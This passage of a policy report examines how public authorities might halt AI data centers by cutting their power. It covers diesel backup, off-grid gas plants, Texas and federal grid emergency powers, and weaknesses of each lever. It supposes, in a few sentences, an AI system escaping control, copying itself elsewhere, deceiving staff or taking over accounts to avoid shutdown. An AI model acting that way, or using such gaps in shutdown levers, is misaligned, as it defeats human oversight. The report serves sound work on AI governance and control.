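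The fire also showed that losing a shared substation can disrupt other customers more than it disrupts a data center. Heathrow Airport lost one of its three supply points and closed for most of the following day because its staff had to reroute power through its internal network. The outage also affected a hospital, several railway stations and four doctors' practices. But users of a new data center less than half a mile from the substation would not have noticed anything, according to The Star's *A fire plunged Heathrow airport into darkness* (2025). If an authority had cut the substation's power to stop one of these data centers, the airport would have closed and the data center would have kept running.

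Grid operators sometimes count on data centers being able to switch to backup generators. According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization, PJM warned large customers during a heat wave in July 2026 that they might have to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but it never gave the order.

### How long the diesel lasts

A site that stays disconnected can run for as long as it has fuel and working generators. A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a site drawing 100 megawatts burns about 27,000 liters an hour, or about 1.3 million liters over 48 hours.

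A road tanker typically carries 30,000 to 40,000 liters, so the site needs roughly one delivery an hour to replace the fuel it burns. The two-day total would fill 43 30,000-liter tankers.

Uptime Institute's Tier Standard, a widely used classification of data center reliability, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators keep enough for one to three days at full load, which would be between 650,000 and 1.9 million liters for a 100-megawatt site. Operators also commonly sign contracts that require suppliers to deliver fuel in an emergency, sometimes ahead of other customers.

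Fuel deliveries add a lot of time even when they replace only part of what the generators burn. Suppose the site starts with 1.3 million liters, burns 27,000 liters an hour, and receives 30,000 liters every two hours. Its stock then shrinks by 12,000 liters an hour and lasts about four and a half days, instead of two days without deliveries. With one delivery every hour, the stock would not shrink, and the site could run until its generators needed repair or maintenance.

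An authority that relied on grid disconnection would therefore also have to stop fuel deliveries and wait for the tanks to run dry. That might be acceptable for ending unauthorized training at a known site, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent that could copy itself elsewhere within hours.

The operator can also make the fuel last longer by switching off some of the computers. The table shows how long 1.3 million liters would last without deliveries.

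| Load still running | Diesel burned per hour | Time until the fuel runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 27,000 liters | 2 days |
| 50 megawatts | 13,500 liters | 4 days |
| 10 megawatts | 2,700 liters | 20 days |

These figures assume that the remaining generators can use all the fuel, but at some sites each generator has its own tank, and staff would have to move fuel between tanks. Even ten megawatts can run many copies of a very large model, so a shortage of diesel would end a large training run long before it forced an operator to stop running a finished model.

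Supplying backup diesel is much harder for the largest campuses. A one-gigawatt site would burn 270,000 liters an hour, or seven to nine tanker loads. Two days' supply would be about 13 million liters. Few developers are likely to want that much diesel on site, and some build permanent power plants instead.

### AI halls with little backup

Developers regularly save the state of a model during training, so after a power failure they can resume from the latest saved version, called a checkpoint. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, which may be minutes or hours of training. For some developers, losing that work costs less than buying generators and batteries for hundreds of megawatts of chips.

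In November 2025, Microsoft announced that reliable grid power had allowed it to do without on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips at Fairwater Atlanta, one of the five largest AI data centers.

It is unclear how many other sites resemble it, and NERC's draft technical reference gives no count. The generator permits that Epoch AI studied suggest a trend, which fits the economics, but they do not show what share of AI computing would stop in a grid outage.

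In a hall without a UPS or generators, the servers would shut down a fraction of a second after the utility opened the breaker. The chips would lose the contents of their working memory, and the training run would end. With batteries but no generators, the servers would run for a few more minutes, long enough to save a checkpoint and shut down properly. In both cases, the model's weights would survive in storage.

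A power loss halts computing only while the power stays off. When it returns, servers can start automatically and software can resume the interrupted job, unless someone has changed the settings. To prevent a restart, the utility would have to keep the breaker open until the responsible authority allowed one, or the operator would have to make sure the machines stayed off.

Even at these sites, some equipment usually has backup. Operators have good reasons to protect storage, network equipment and the systems that manage the building, and they may also protect servers that answer customers' requests. Generator permits do not show which machines would receive the backup power. A campus with 600 megawatts of IT load and 60 megawatts of generators would lose at least nine tenths of its computing in a long grid outage. If cooling and other equipment used 10 megawatts of the generators' output,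 the remaining 50 megawatts could still power about 400 AI racks.

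## What changes when a data center makes its own power?

A disconnected data center that runs on diesel eventually needs more fuel deliveries, while one with its own gas plant can keep running as long as a pipeline supplies it. If the site has no grid connection, the electric utility can't cut its power by opening a breaker. Officials who want the power off then have to go through the company that runs the plant, the company that supplies its gas, or the regulators who license the plant.

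Engineers call on-site generation "behind-the-meter" power because it sits on the customer's side of the meter that measures electricity from the grid. Most of it burns natural gas. Developers choose it mainly to save time, since a grid connection can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. Cost matters much less. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of a plant for an isolated one-gigawatt data center at about $5 billion. It estimates that the data center can earn $100 billion a year from inference, so the plant would cost less than three weeks of revenue.

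### Who holds the controls

Some sites have both a power plant and a grid connection. Stargate Abilene uses on-site gas and grid power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At such a site, the utility controls the grid connection and the plant's operator controls the turbines. Whether either could stop the computing alone depends on how much power each source supplies.

Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the range with a 1,000-megawatt data center. The table uses their examples to calculate how many megawatts could keep running after losing one source, not counting batteries and diesel. The last two rows assume the same 1,200-megawatt plant.

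| Arrangement | On-site plant | Most the site can draw from the grid | Still running without the grid | Still running without the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly grid | 250 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Mainly plant, full grid connection | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mainly plant, small grid connection | 1,200 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Plant sells to the grid, site draws nothing from it | 1,200 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
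| Off-grid | 1,200 | No connection | 1,000 | 0 |

If the grid and the on-site plant can each power the whole data center, the utility and the plant operator have to act together to halt it. If the plant only sells its power to the grid, the data center is still electrically connected to the grid. In Texas, the grid operator can require some plants shared with data centers to send their output back to the grid.

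Other developers build a power plant to use until they can connect to the grid. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers it would have to wait many years for a connection. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run the data center on its own plant since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. For now, Vantage controls all of the site's power. A newer project near Midland, Texas, would start with 486 megawatts of on-site power in late 2027 and could add a grid connection of up to 800 megawatts as early as 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus*.

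The utility may not gain much control over these sites when it eventually connects them to the grid. Developers often plan to keep the generators as backup, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done at Colossus 1 in Memphis. A data center that keeps its former main power plant as backup could run without the grid for as long as it kept receiving gas.

An off-grid site doesn't use a grid connection. Nexus Data Centers is building one for Anthropic south of Dallas, and told regulators that the site's power plant won't be "physically interconnected with any utility" (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). Some off-grid sites may connect later. Amazon, for example, plans a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, for a campus that would start off-grid and move to grid service when it can (Thomas, 2026, *Scoop*).

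One or more private companies hold all the controls at an off-grid site. xAI built its own plant for Colossus 2. Some data center developers build the plant along with the computer halls and lease out both. In other projects, the tech company signs one contract for the data center and another with a power company, which guarantees a certain capacity and uptime. In a crisis, a power company that stopped its engines without a legal order or its customer's consent could breach those contractual guarantees.

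### How much on-site power there is

Published estimates of data centers' on-site power range from 2 gigawatts to more than 100, largely because they count different things. In March 2026, BloombergNEF found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 gigawatts planned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The planned capacity was spread across 115 projects, almost 90 percent of them in the United States. Only about 7.5 gigawatts were under construction.

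In February 2026, Cleanview counted 46 American data centers that planned to generate their own power. Their combined capacity was 56 gigawatts, about 30 percent of all planned data center capacity in the country. Cleanview used permits, equipment deals and announcements, and identified specific equipment deals for about two thirds of the projects.

The energy analytics company Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new data center demand in the United States from 2026 to 2030, or about 36 percent of all additions (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). That percentage is close to Cleanview's, but the total is much smaller, because Enverus doesn't expect most of what developers have announced to be finished by 2030.

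The estimates also differ because some measure the capacity of power plants and others measure the demand they serve. An off-grid site needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns, so its capacity exceeds its demand. Enverus puts the necessary capacity at 1.1 times demand for small engines and fuel cells and about 1.5 times for large turbines. This difference explains only a small part of the gap between 22.5 and 114 gigawatts.

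Cleanview's June 2026 update found that developers had completed these plants at four sites, totaling 2 gigawatts, most of it at xAI's two Memphis-area data centers. Six more sites were nearly complete and would bring the total to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. The update projected 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects with signed tenants finish on time.

Operating capacity nearly doubled between the June report and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to Thomas (2026) in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. That would put operating capacity near 4 gigawatts, already above the June forecast for the end of the year. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment in the United States by then. The two figures are compatible because plants also have to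 run cooling and keep engines in reserve.

Holbrook and colleagues also count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for AI data centers. Orders are better evidence than announcements, but some buyers are already reselling turbines from failed projects. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports a much stricter count by the risk analysis firm Occam Edge. The firm included only projects where on-site power is the main supply and found 12, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity.

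Most AI computing therefore still depends on the grid. But several of the largest planned campuses don't, and the share is growing quickly.

### The Shackelford County campus

One of the largest off-grid sites under construction is Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, about 20 kilometers from Stargate Abilene. It is being built for OpenAI and will have ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects that it will hold the equivalent of 3.6 million H100 chips, about two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now. There are no public plans to connect it to the grid, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*.

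Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the campus would use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or at least 2.1 gigawatts in total. On November 19, the state gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*. The largest engines produce 4.8 megawatts each, less than 0.2 percent of the total.

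If cooling and other overheads add 30 percent to the IT load, as they do on average at the sites Epoch AI tracks, the finished campus will draw about 1.8 gigawatts, and the plant will have more than 700 megawatts to spare. VoltaGrid could take dozens of engines offline for repairs without interrupting any computing, so a shutdown order that covered only a few engines would not interrupt it either. To halt the campus through its power supply, VoltaGrid would have to shut down the whole plant.

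Several other companies could also switch off something they control. Energy Transfer could stop supplying gas, Vantage could cut the power inside the buildings it runs, Oracle could shut down the servers that hold its chips, and OpenAI could end the jobs it runs on them. None of them would need a utility's help, but an official would need a legal basis for ordering any of them to act.

Shutting down the whole plant might achieve more here than disconnecting a conventional data center from the grid, because the permit filing that Cleanview describes lists no large diesel fleet that could replace the gas engines. The filing does list 20 diesel engines for a black start, which means restarting a power plant without help from the grid. VoltaGrid could therefore restart the site whenever it chose, and no utility could prevent this by keeping a breaker open.

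The state had some influence over the project's size while VoltaGrid was waiting for this permit. An earlier permit allowed only 210 engines and 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs, but Vantage was already building all ten halls. If the state had refused the larger permit, the earlier one would still have allowed about 545 megawatts of IT power after overheads, not far below Fairwater Atlanta's IT power today.

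Estimates of the opening date differ. Vantage and Oracle were aiming for the second half of 2026, and Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that operations were about to start. Epoch AI found no computing power online in July. Based on state construction filings, it expects the first building to open in August 2027 and the last in November 2028.

### What public authorities lose

When a site leaves the grid, the utility can no longer cut its power by opening a breaker, and the grid operator can no longer order it to reduce demand in an emergency. The state also loses the influence it has over a project waiting for a connection. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Going off grid*, off-grid sites skip the technical studies that grid-connected ones go through. Officials may therefore know less about their equipment.

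Some supporters of off-grid power see this as an advantage. An opinion column in RTO Insider argued that having no grid connection "means freedom from political meddling", and warned that a future president might want to cut off electricity to data centers. It also described Senator Tom Cotton's proposed DATA Act, which would exempt large users from regulation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Latitude Media's *The growing free market push to let data centers go off grid* reports that some free-market advocates want to go further and let off-grid data centers avoid utility regulation altogether.

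It is less clear that developers leave the grid to avoid being shut off. pv magazine's *Energy storage reshapes data center siting amid US regulatory pressure* (2025) reported that a Texas law allowing utilities to disconnect large customers in grid emergencies was pushing data centers toward independence from the grid, but it drew on a fuel-cell supplier that benefits from such a shift. *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, gives the difficulty of connecting to the grid as the main reason. One developer it quotes prefers grid-connected campuses and hopes to connect its newer projects eventually.

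Losing the ability to halt a site by opening the breaker matters little if the site would otherwise have had full backup, because its computers would have kept running. It matters much more at a campus that would otherwise have resembled Fairwater Atlanta, which has no backup for its AI chips.

### Which levers remain

The plant operator can act fastest. Gas engines and smaller turbines can shut down within minutes, but batteries and diesel generators may keep the servers running. Many gas-powered sites use large batteries to smooth the rapid swings in demand that AI training causes. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, said its data center clients install batteries with, on average, half the power capacity of their gas plants. These batteries would run down without the plant, but diesel generators could continue for much longer. In July 2026, an off-grid data center in Virginia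 lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on backup diesel, according to Axios.

A gas supplier could also stop a plant from outside the site by cutting off its fuel. Gas plants normally burn fuel as it arrives, so most would have to stop soon after the supply ended, probably within hours. Some have a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn another fuel. Power companies can truck in compressed gas, but trucks could hardly replace the pipeline at a gigawatt campus. By Holbrook and colleagues' figures, 750 megawatts of engines need about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, so Shackelford would need around 360 million at full load.

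A supplier would need a reason to cut off a data center's gas. Pipeline companies can cut back customers with interruptible contracts when capacity is tight, but large data centers want firm contracts that guarantee delivery. In Texas, some developers now build their own pipelines, as Crusoe is doing for the Abilene plant. An independent company then no longer has full control over the fuel.

Air permits give state officials the most influence before a plant opens. Regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would produce if it ran at full power all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs a full federal review, which can take years. Many developers stay just below that threshold by accepting a limit on fuel or operating hours. The limit restricts how much a plant can run over a year but gives regulators no quick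 way to stop it on a given day.

Permits and pipelines can delay a site for months, as they have at Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, another campus for OpenAI. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the developer withdrew its plans for gas turbines and reapplied with fuel cells. In July 2026 the state's top land official rejected the pipeline for the fuel cells, and in August the state supreme court paused the new air permit process. The pipeline contract required gas to arrive in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues estimate that it will arrive in April or May 2027.

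Texas issues permits much faster. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant received a standard permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee. Simon (2026) reports in *This permit, common for dry cleaners* that Texas has let AI data centers start up new sources of pollution under such permits with no public notice or environmental review. Neighbors and officials outside the permitting agency then have little chance to raise concerns before a plant runs.

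In September 2026, Governor Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to pause data center permits. Thomas saw no approvals of on-site gas plants in the state's database for almost two months, but two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions related to data centers in the weeks after the order (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The regulator resumed approvals in November, after Abbott lost his bid for re-election (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

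Using air pollution law against a running plant is even slower. xAI powers Colossus 2 with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators had let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months because the turbines counted as temporary. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over 27 of them, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

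On May 6, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). By mid-May there were 57 turbines, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that switching off power for AI would threaten national security. Mississippi's governor also backed the company, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

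The judge refused to dismiss the case on October 30, more than six months after it began, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The ruling let the case continue but did not order any turbine to stop. The plaintiffs also seek penalties of up to $124,400 a day. By Holbrook and colleagues' revenue estimate, a one-gigawatt data center could earn about $270 million in that time, so a fine of this size would give its owner little reason to shut down.

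The table shows how quickly each lever might work at an off-grid site. The first two times are estimates based on how the equipment works, and the others come from the cases above.

| Lever | Who would use it | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the plant | Plant operator | Minutes | The operator may refuse, and batteries or diesel may take over |
| Stopping the gas | Supplier or pipeline company | Hours | Firm contracts and stored fuel |
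| Withholding a permit or pipeline route | State officials | Months of delay | Works only before the plant is running |
| Enforcing pollution law | Regulators and courts | Months or longer | The case has to be about pollution |

### Does one owner make a halt easier?

A company that controls both the power plant and the computers can shut both down without asking anyone else, including a utility or a separate power company, and keep them off until it is safe to restart. xAI comes close to having this control at Colossus 2, although its customers there include Anthropic.

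A willing owner can shut down its servers even at a grid-connected site. Owning the power plant gives the owner a second way to do so, which would help if the normal shutdown failed. An unwilling owner becomes harder to stop, because no other company can cut the electricity. The site also becomes harder to stop if an AI system has deceived the owner's staff or taken over its accounts, since that one failure could disable both ways of shutting down.

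Colossus 2 also spans two states, with its computers in Tennessee and its power plant in Mississippi, so officials in each state have direct authority over only one part of the operation. The owner can coordinate both sites quickly, but a state that wanted to compel a halt might need the other state's help or a federal order.

A separate power company, such as VoltaGrid at Shackelford, restores some independence because it can stop the plant even if the data center's staff refuse to cooperate. Without a large fleet of backup generators, this would end nearly all of the computing once the batteries ran down. On-site power can therefore make a halt physically easier than at a data center with full diesel backup, but legally harder to compel.

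A government could reduce the legal difficulty by requiring plant operators to name an emergency contact and obey a lawful order to stop. This would probably need new legislation, because air permits deal with pollution. The requirement would be easiest to impose before a plant receives its permit, but data centers in Texas already have permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power, according to Thomas. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, has said she lacks the authority to stop data centers that already have permits.

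## Can grid authorities order a data center off the grid?

Grid authorities can order some data centers to stop drawing power from the grid, but only during an electricity shortage, and the data centers may keep computing on backup power. These orders don't apply to off-grid sites. They still matter for a halt because they are one of the few existing ways for someone outside the company to cut a running data center's electricity supply at short notice.

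### How grid operators shed load

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Grid operators prevent this by cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied, which engineers call shedding load. If the frequency drops suddenly, automatic relays shed load before anyone can react. When a shortage develops more slowly, operators take a series of milder steps first.

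North American grid operators announce a worsening power shortage through three levels of energy emergency alert. At level 1, all available power plants are in use. At level 2, the operator calls on customers who have agreed to use less power to do so. At level 3, the operator is cutting off, or is about to cut off, firm load, meaning customers who expect uninterrupted service. A chart in PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) lists three actions at level 3: emergency use of backup generators, a reduction in voltage, and a "manual load dump".

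The grid operator usually tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility's control room chooses which lines to switch off and opens the breakers. If each neighborhood line carries ten megawatts, to cut 500 megawatts the utility must find 50 lines that don't serve a hospital or a water plant, then rotate the outage so that nobody goes without heat for too long. Disconnecting one 500-megawatt data center would reduce demand by the same amount and, if each home draws four kilowatts in severe weather, keep the power on in 125,000 homes. Unlike most homes, the data center probably has generators.

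Fairness is another reason to cut power to large customers. In February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, millions of Texas households lost power while industrial plants nearby kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the state's new law should stop large loads from "drinking the milkshake of all other Texas power customers". A Texas Legislature committee analysis of the bill likewise says that large loads should share the obligation to shed load, to protect residential customers from outages.

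### What Texas Senate Bill 6 allows

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, gives ERCOT, the state's grid operator, several ways to reduce large customers' electricity demand in a shortage. Each applies to a different group of them.

One is an order to use backup power or cut demand. It applies to customers who request a new or expanded connection that brings a single site above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission may lower. These customers must tell their utility about their backup generators, and the utility must pass the information to ERCOT. The statute counts generators as backup only if they cannot export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand.

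ERCOT sets a point, before or during an energy emergency, at which it may warn these customers that an order could follow. It must then use all the reserves and demand reductions it can buy in the market, except those that keep the frequency stable, before it may direct the utility to require a customer to start its generators or reduce its load.

The customer chooses between the two, and an AI company has a strong financial reason to keep running on its generators. Based on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of what inference can earn, a 100-megawatt site makes more than $1 million an hour. Diesel for its generators would cost about $27,000 an hour, at a dollar a liter.

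The statute's definition excludes data centers with backup for less than half of their demand, so ERCOT cannot give them this order. This excludes sites built like Fairwater Atlanta, which has no backup for its AI chips, even though the order would be most effective at stopping the computing at such sites.

The Texas law also provides for firm load shed, in which the utility cuts off large customers whether or not they have backup. Every utility that serves customers directly from the transmission grid must have a protocol for curtailing them, and must install any equipment the protocol requires before the customer connects. The utility has to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", so it can act without doing so if there is no time. The requirement covers only load connected after December 31, 2025, and exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

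This clause refers to curtailing the load without specifying a remote switch, and it contains no 75-megawatt threshold. Utility Dive nevertheless describes it as a power to disconnect loads of 75 megawatts or more with mandatory shutoff equipment. The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, reads it as covering all non-critical loads that connect at transmission voltage after 2025. The threshold doesn't matter for a gigawatt campus, but it could determine whether the clause covers a 40-megawatt site, which is large enough to run many copies of a trained model.

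ERCOT must also create a paid service in which customers with at least 75 megawatts of demand bid to reduce it before an expected emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice and must keep it reduced until the emergency ends or they can safely raise it again. Customers who already cut their use when prices rise cannot take part, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for cuts they would make anyway.

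Special rules apply when a new large load is set up beside an existing power plant and takes electricity directly from it. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the arrangement once it has the necessary information, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement is automatically approved. The conditions must require the plant to return at least as much power to the grid as it previously offered whenever ERCOT directs it to ahead of an expected emergency. They may also require the data center to reduce its load.

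### Who presses the switch in Texas?

In a shortage, ERCOT's control room decides that Texas needs to cut demand on the grid and contacts the utility. If ERCOT orders a data center to use backup power or reduce demand, the utility passes the order on, and the data center's staff start the generators or shut down servers. If ERCOT orders firm load shed, the utility can cut the data center's power itself. No one involved needs to go to court or know what the servers are doing.

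The Texas Legislature left important details to the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT. "Reasonable notice" of a backup order could mean minutes or hours, and ERCOT chooses how severe a shortage must be before it gives notice. Regulators have been introducing the wider system in stages, with the Batch Zero connection studies in June 2026 and the rules for staying connected during voltage dips in July.

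The law will cover more data centers as new ones connect. Its firm load shed clause does not cover large loads that connected before 2026, but it would cover nearly all of the hundreds of gigawatts still in the queue, to the extent that developers build them and connect them to the transmission grid.

### The Energy Department's emergency orders

The federal government can intervene in a shortage under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which applies when the Secretary of Energy determines that an emergency exists. In January 2026, the Department of Energy used it to make data centers' backup generators available to grid operators.

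On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to ask the nation's grid operators to be ready to use backup generation at data centers and other large facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026). ERCOT applied for an order two days later because it expected the storm's effect on demand to create a significant risk of emergency conditions, according to its *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

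The department issued the order the same day. It let ERCOT direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, either during a level 3 alert or just before declaring one, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The order took effect immediately and expired at 11:59 p.m. on January 27.

On January 26, the Department of Energy issued similar orders for PJM and for Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas (*Secretary Wright issues two emergency orders to stabilize the grid*, 2026). All of these orders were permissions, so the grid operator or utility still had to decide whether to use them.

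The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). The Texas order exempted backup generation that served a critical need, including at defense sites. An operator that considered its AI work critical would have had a reason to claim the exemption.

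A grid operator might want a federal order as well as a state law because of air pollution rules. Diesel generators usually have permits for limited use, and the Texas law does not authorize anyone to break an emissions limit. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the January orders put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could force data centers to run on diesel. ERCOT separately asked that power plants be allowed to keep running despite environmental restrictions, which led to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-04* (2026).

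The January orders show that the federal government can act within a day when it has clear authority and a willing applicant. But their purpose was to get more generators running, not to halt data centers. Section 202(c) allows the Secretary to require temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. It does not mention cutting off a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing.

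PJM's warning to large customers during the July 2026 heat wave followed the same approach, but the order to switch to generators never came. Even this modest power has therefore had little large-scale use.

### Why federal regulators rejected PJM's plan

PJM wanted a permanent arrangement. In a filing on August 13, 2026, it forecast that peak demand would grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 gigawatts of the increase, according to Power Magazine. In July, PJM's auction to secure power for 2028 and 2029 had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

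Under the plan, new data centers and other loads of at least 50 megawatts could connect without adding new power plants, but they would be the first to lose grid power in a shortage. The rule would have started on June 1, 2027. PJM would have cut their power at alert level 1, well before cutting power to households, and said that data centers with backup generators could switch to them. A developer could avoid being cut first by arranging its own new supply. Beginning with the auction for 2029 and 2030, PJM would have stopped buying capacity for loads without such supply.

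FERC, which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, rejected most of the plan on October 9. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Data centers buy their electricity at retail, and states regulate retail service. FERC objected that PJM's rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (order quoted in Gayed). *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) also attributes most of the rejection to the states' authority.

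After the decision, PJM can still order a utility to shed a certain number of megawatts in an emergency, and the utility can still include a data center in the cut. But PJM could not use a federal tariff to require that one class of retail customer be cut first. Texas could impose that requirement because its legislature has authority over retail service and most of its grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

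Federal regulators have more authority when a data center shares a site with a power plant. FERC claims exclusive authority over connecting power plants to the interstate transmission system, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, and loads at these shared sites can take service on terms that allow curtailment before an emergency.

FERC let PJM keep its definition of a large load and a registry of such loads, which took effect on October 12. As PJM proposed it, the registry would cover existing and new customers of at least 50 megawatts and record each one's size, location, start date, backup generation and fuel. States, utilities and regulators could see the data, subject to confidentiality rules. For someone planning a halt, the registry may be more useful than the curtailment rules FERC rejected. Those rules would have moved data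 centers onto their generators, while the registry would help officials learn in advance which sites have generators and what fuel they burn.

PJM may propose the rejected parts again in another form. FERC (2026) had already ordered PJM in June 2026 to defend its large-load rules, noting concerns that grid operators were not connecting these customers efficiently. Several operators responded in November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own supply, and clearer costs.

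### Powers made for shortages

The table compares the main powers. In each case, a data center with enough backup can comply fully without stopping a single chip.

| Power | Who gives the order | What triggers it | Can computing continue on backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas order to use backup or cut demand | ERCOT, through the utility | A shortage that market services have not solved | Yes, at the customer's choice |
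| Texas firm load shed | ERCOT, carried out by the utility | A shortage severe enough to cut firm load | Yes, if the site has backup |
| Texas paid service | ERCOT, with at least 24 hours' notice | An expected emergency | Nothing in the statute rules it out |
| Energy Department orders, January 2026 | ERCOT, PJM or Duke, with federal permission | A grid emergency, as a last resort | Yes, this is the purpose |
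| PJM's rejected plan | PJM, through the utility | A level 1 alert | Yes |

The grid operator measures success by how much less power customers draw from the grid, so it counts a data center's switch to diesel generators as a success even if the site is still running the AI system that officials are worried about.

The trigger for these powers is just as much of an obstacle, because none of them apply when the grid has power to spare. An AI system could escape human control at such a time, for example on a mild spring night. An operator that declared a false shortage to cut off a particular data center would be acting outside its authority, and the company could challenge it in court.

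These powers also end when the shortage ends. The January order for Texas lasted less than four days, and a customer in the Texas paid service can resume drawing power once the alert is over. But a halt has to last until someone with authority decides that a restart is safe, and that decision might have nothing to do with the weather.

If a law outside the grid powers authorized officials to halt an AI facility, a utility that had prepared for firm load shed could use those preparations to cut off the facility's grid power. It would already have the equipment to do so, a protocol for using it and staff who have to know whom to call. Someone would still have to shut down any backup power.

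### Could a connection agreement require more?

A data center that wants grid power has to accept the utility's conditions before it connects. Texas already requires developers to provide information about backup generators, prove that they control the land, show evidence of a financial commitment, and disclose whether they have made a similar connection request elsewhere in the state. Regulators could add conditions aimed at AI, such as disclosing what the computers are for or maintaining a procedure for shutting down the whole site.

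Disclosure would be the easier of the two to add, but the information could quickly go out of date. A company can switch its chips from training to inference within a day, and the owner of a colocation data center may not know what its tenants are running. Officials would learn little from a declaration made two years before opening. They would get more use from an up-to-date list of the companies that control the servers, with an emergency contact for each and a record of which rooms have backup power. The Texas law keeps customers' sensitive information confidential, so a new rule would also have to let emergency officials see it.

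A required shutdown procedure would need to cover backup power as well as the grid connection. The operator might have to show that it could stop the servers, prevent the generators from starting, and keep the site off until an authorized person allowed a restart. A utility could check the breaker and the meter, but it doesn't have the expertise to confirm that an AI system has stopped, so another agency would probably have to inspect and test the procedure.

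The utility's harshest penalty would be to refuse or withdraw service. That would put pressure on a company, because running a large site on diesel for weeks is expensive and its air permits may not allow it, but it wouldn't affect an AI system that had already escaped its operator's control. The agreement therefore has to secure the owner's preparation and cooperation in advance, because enforcing it afterward would take far too long.

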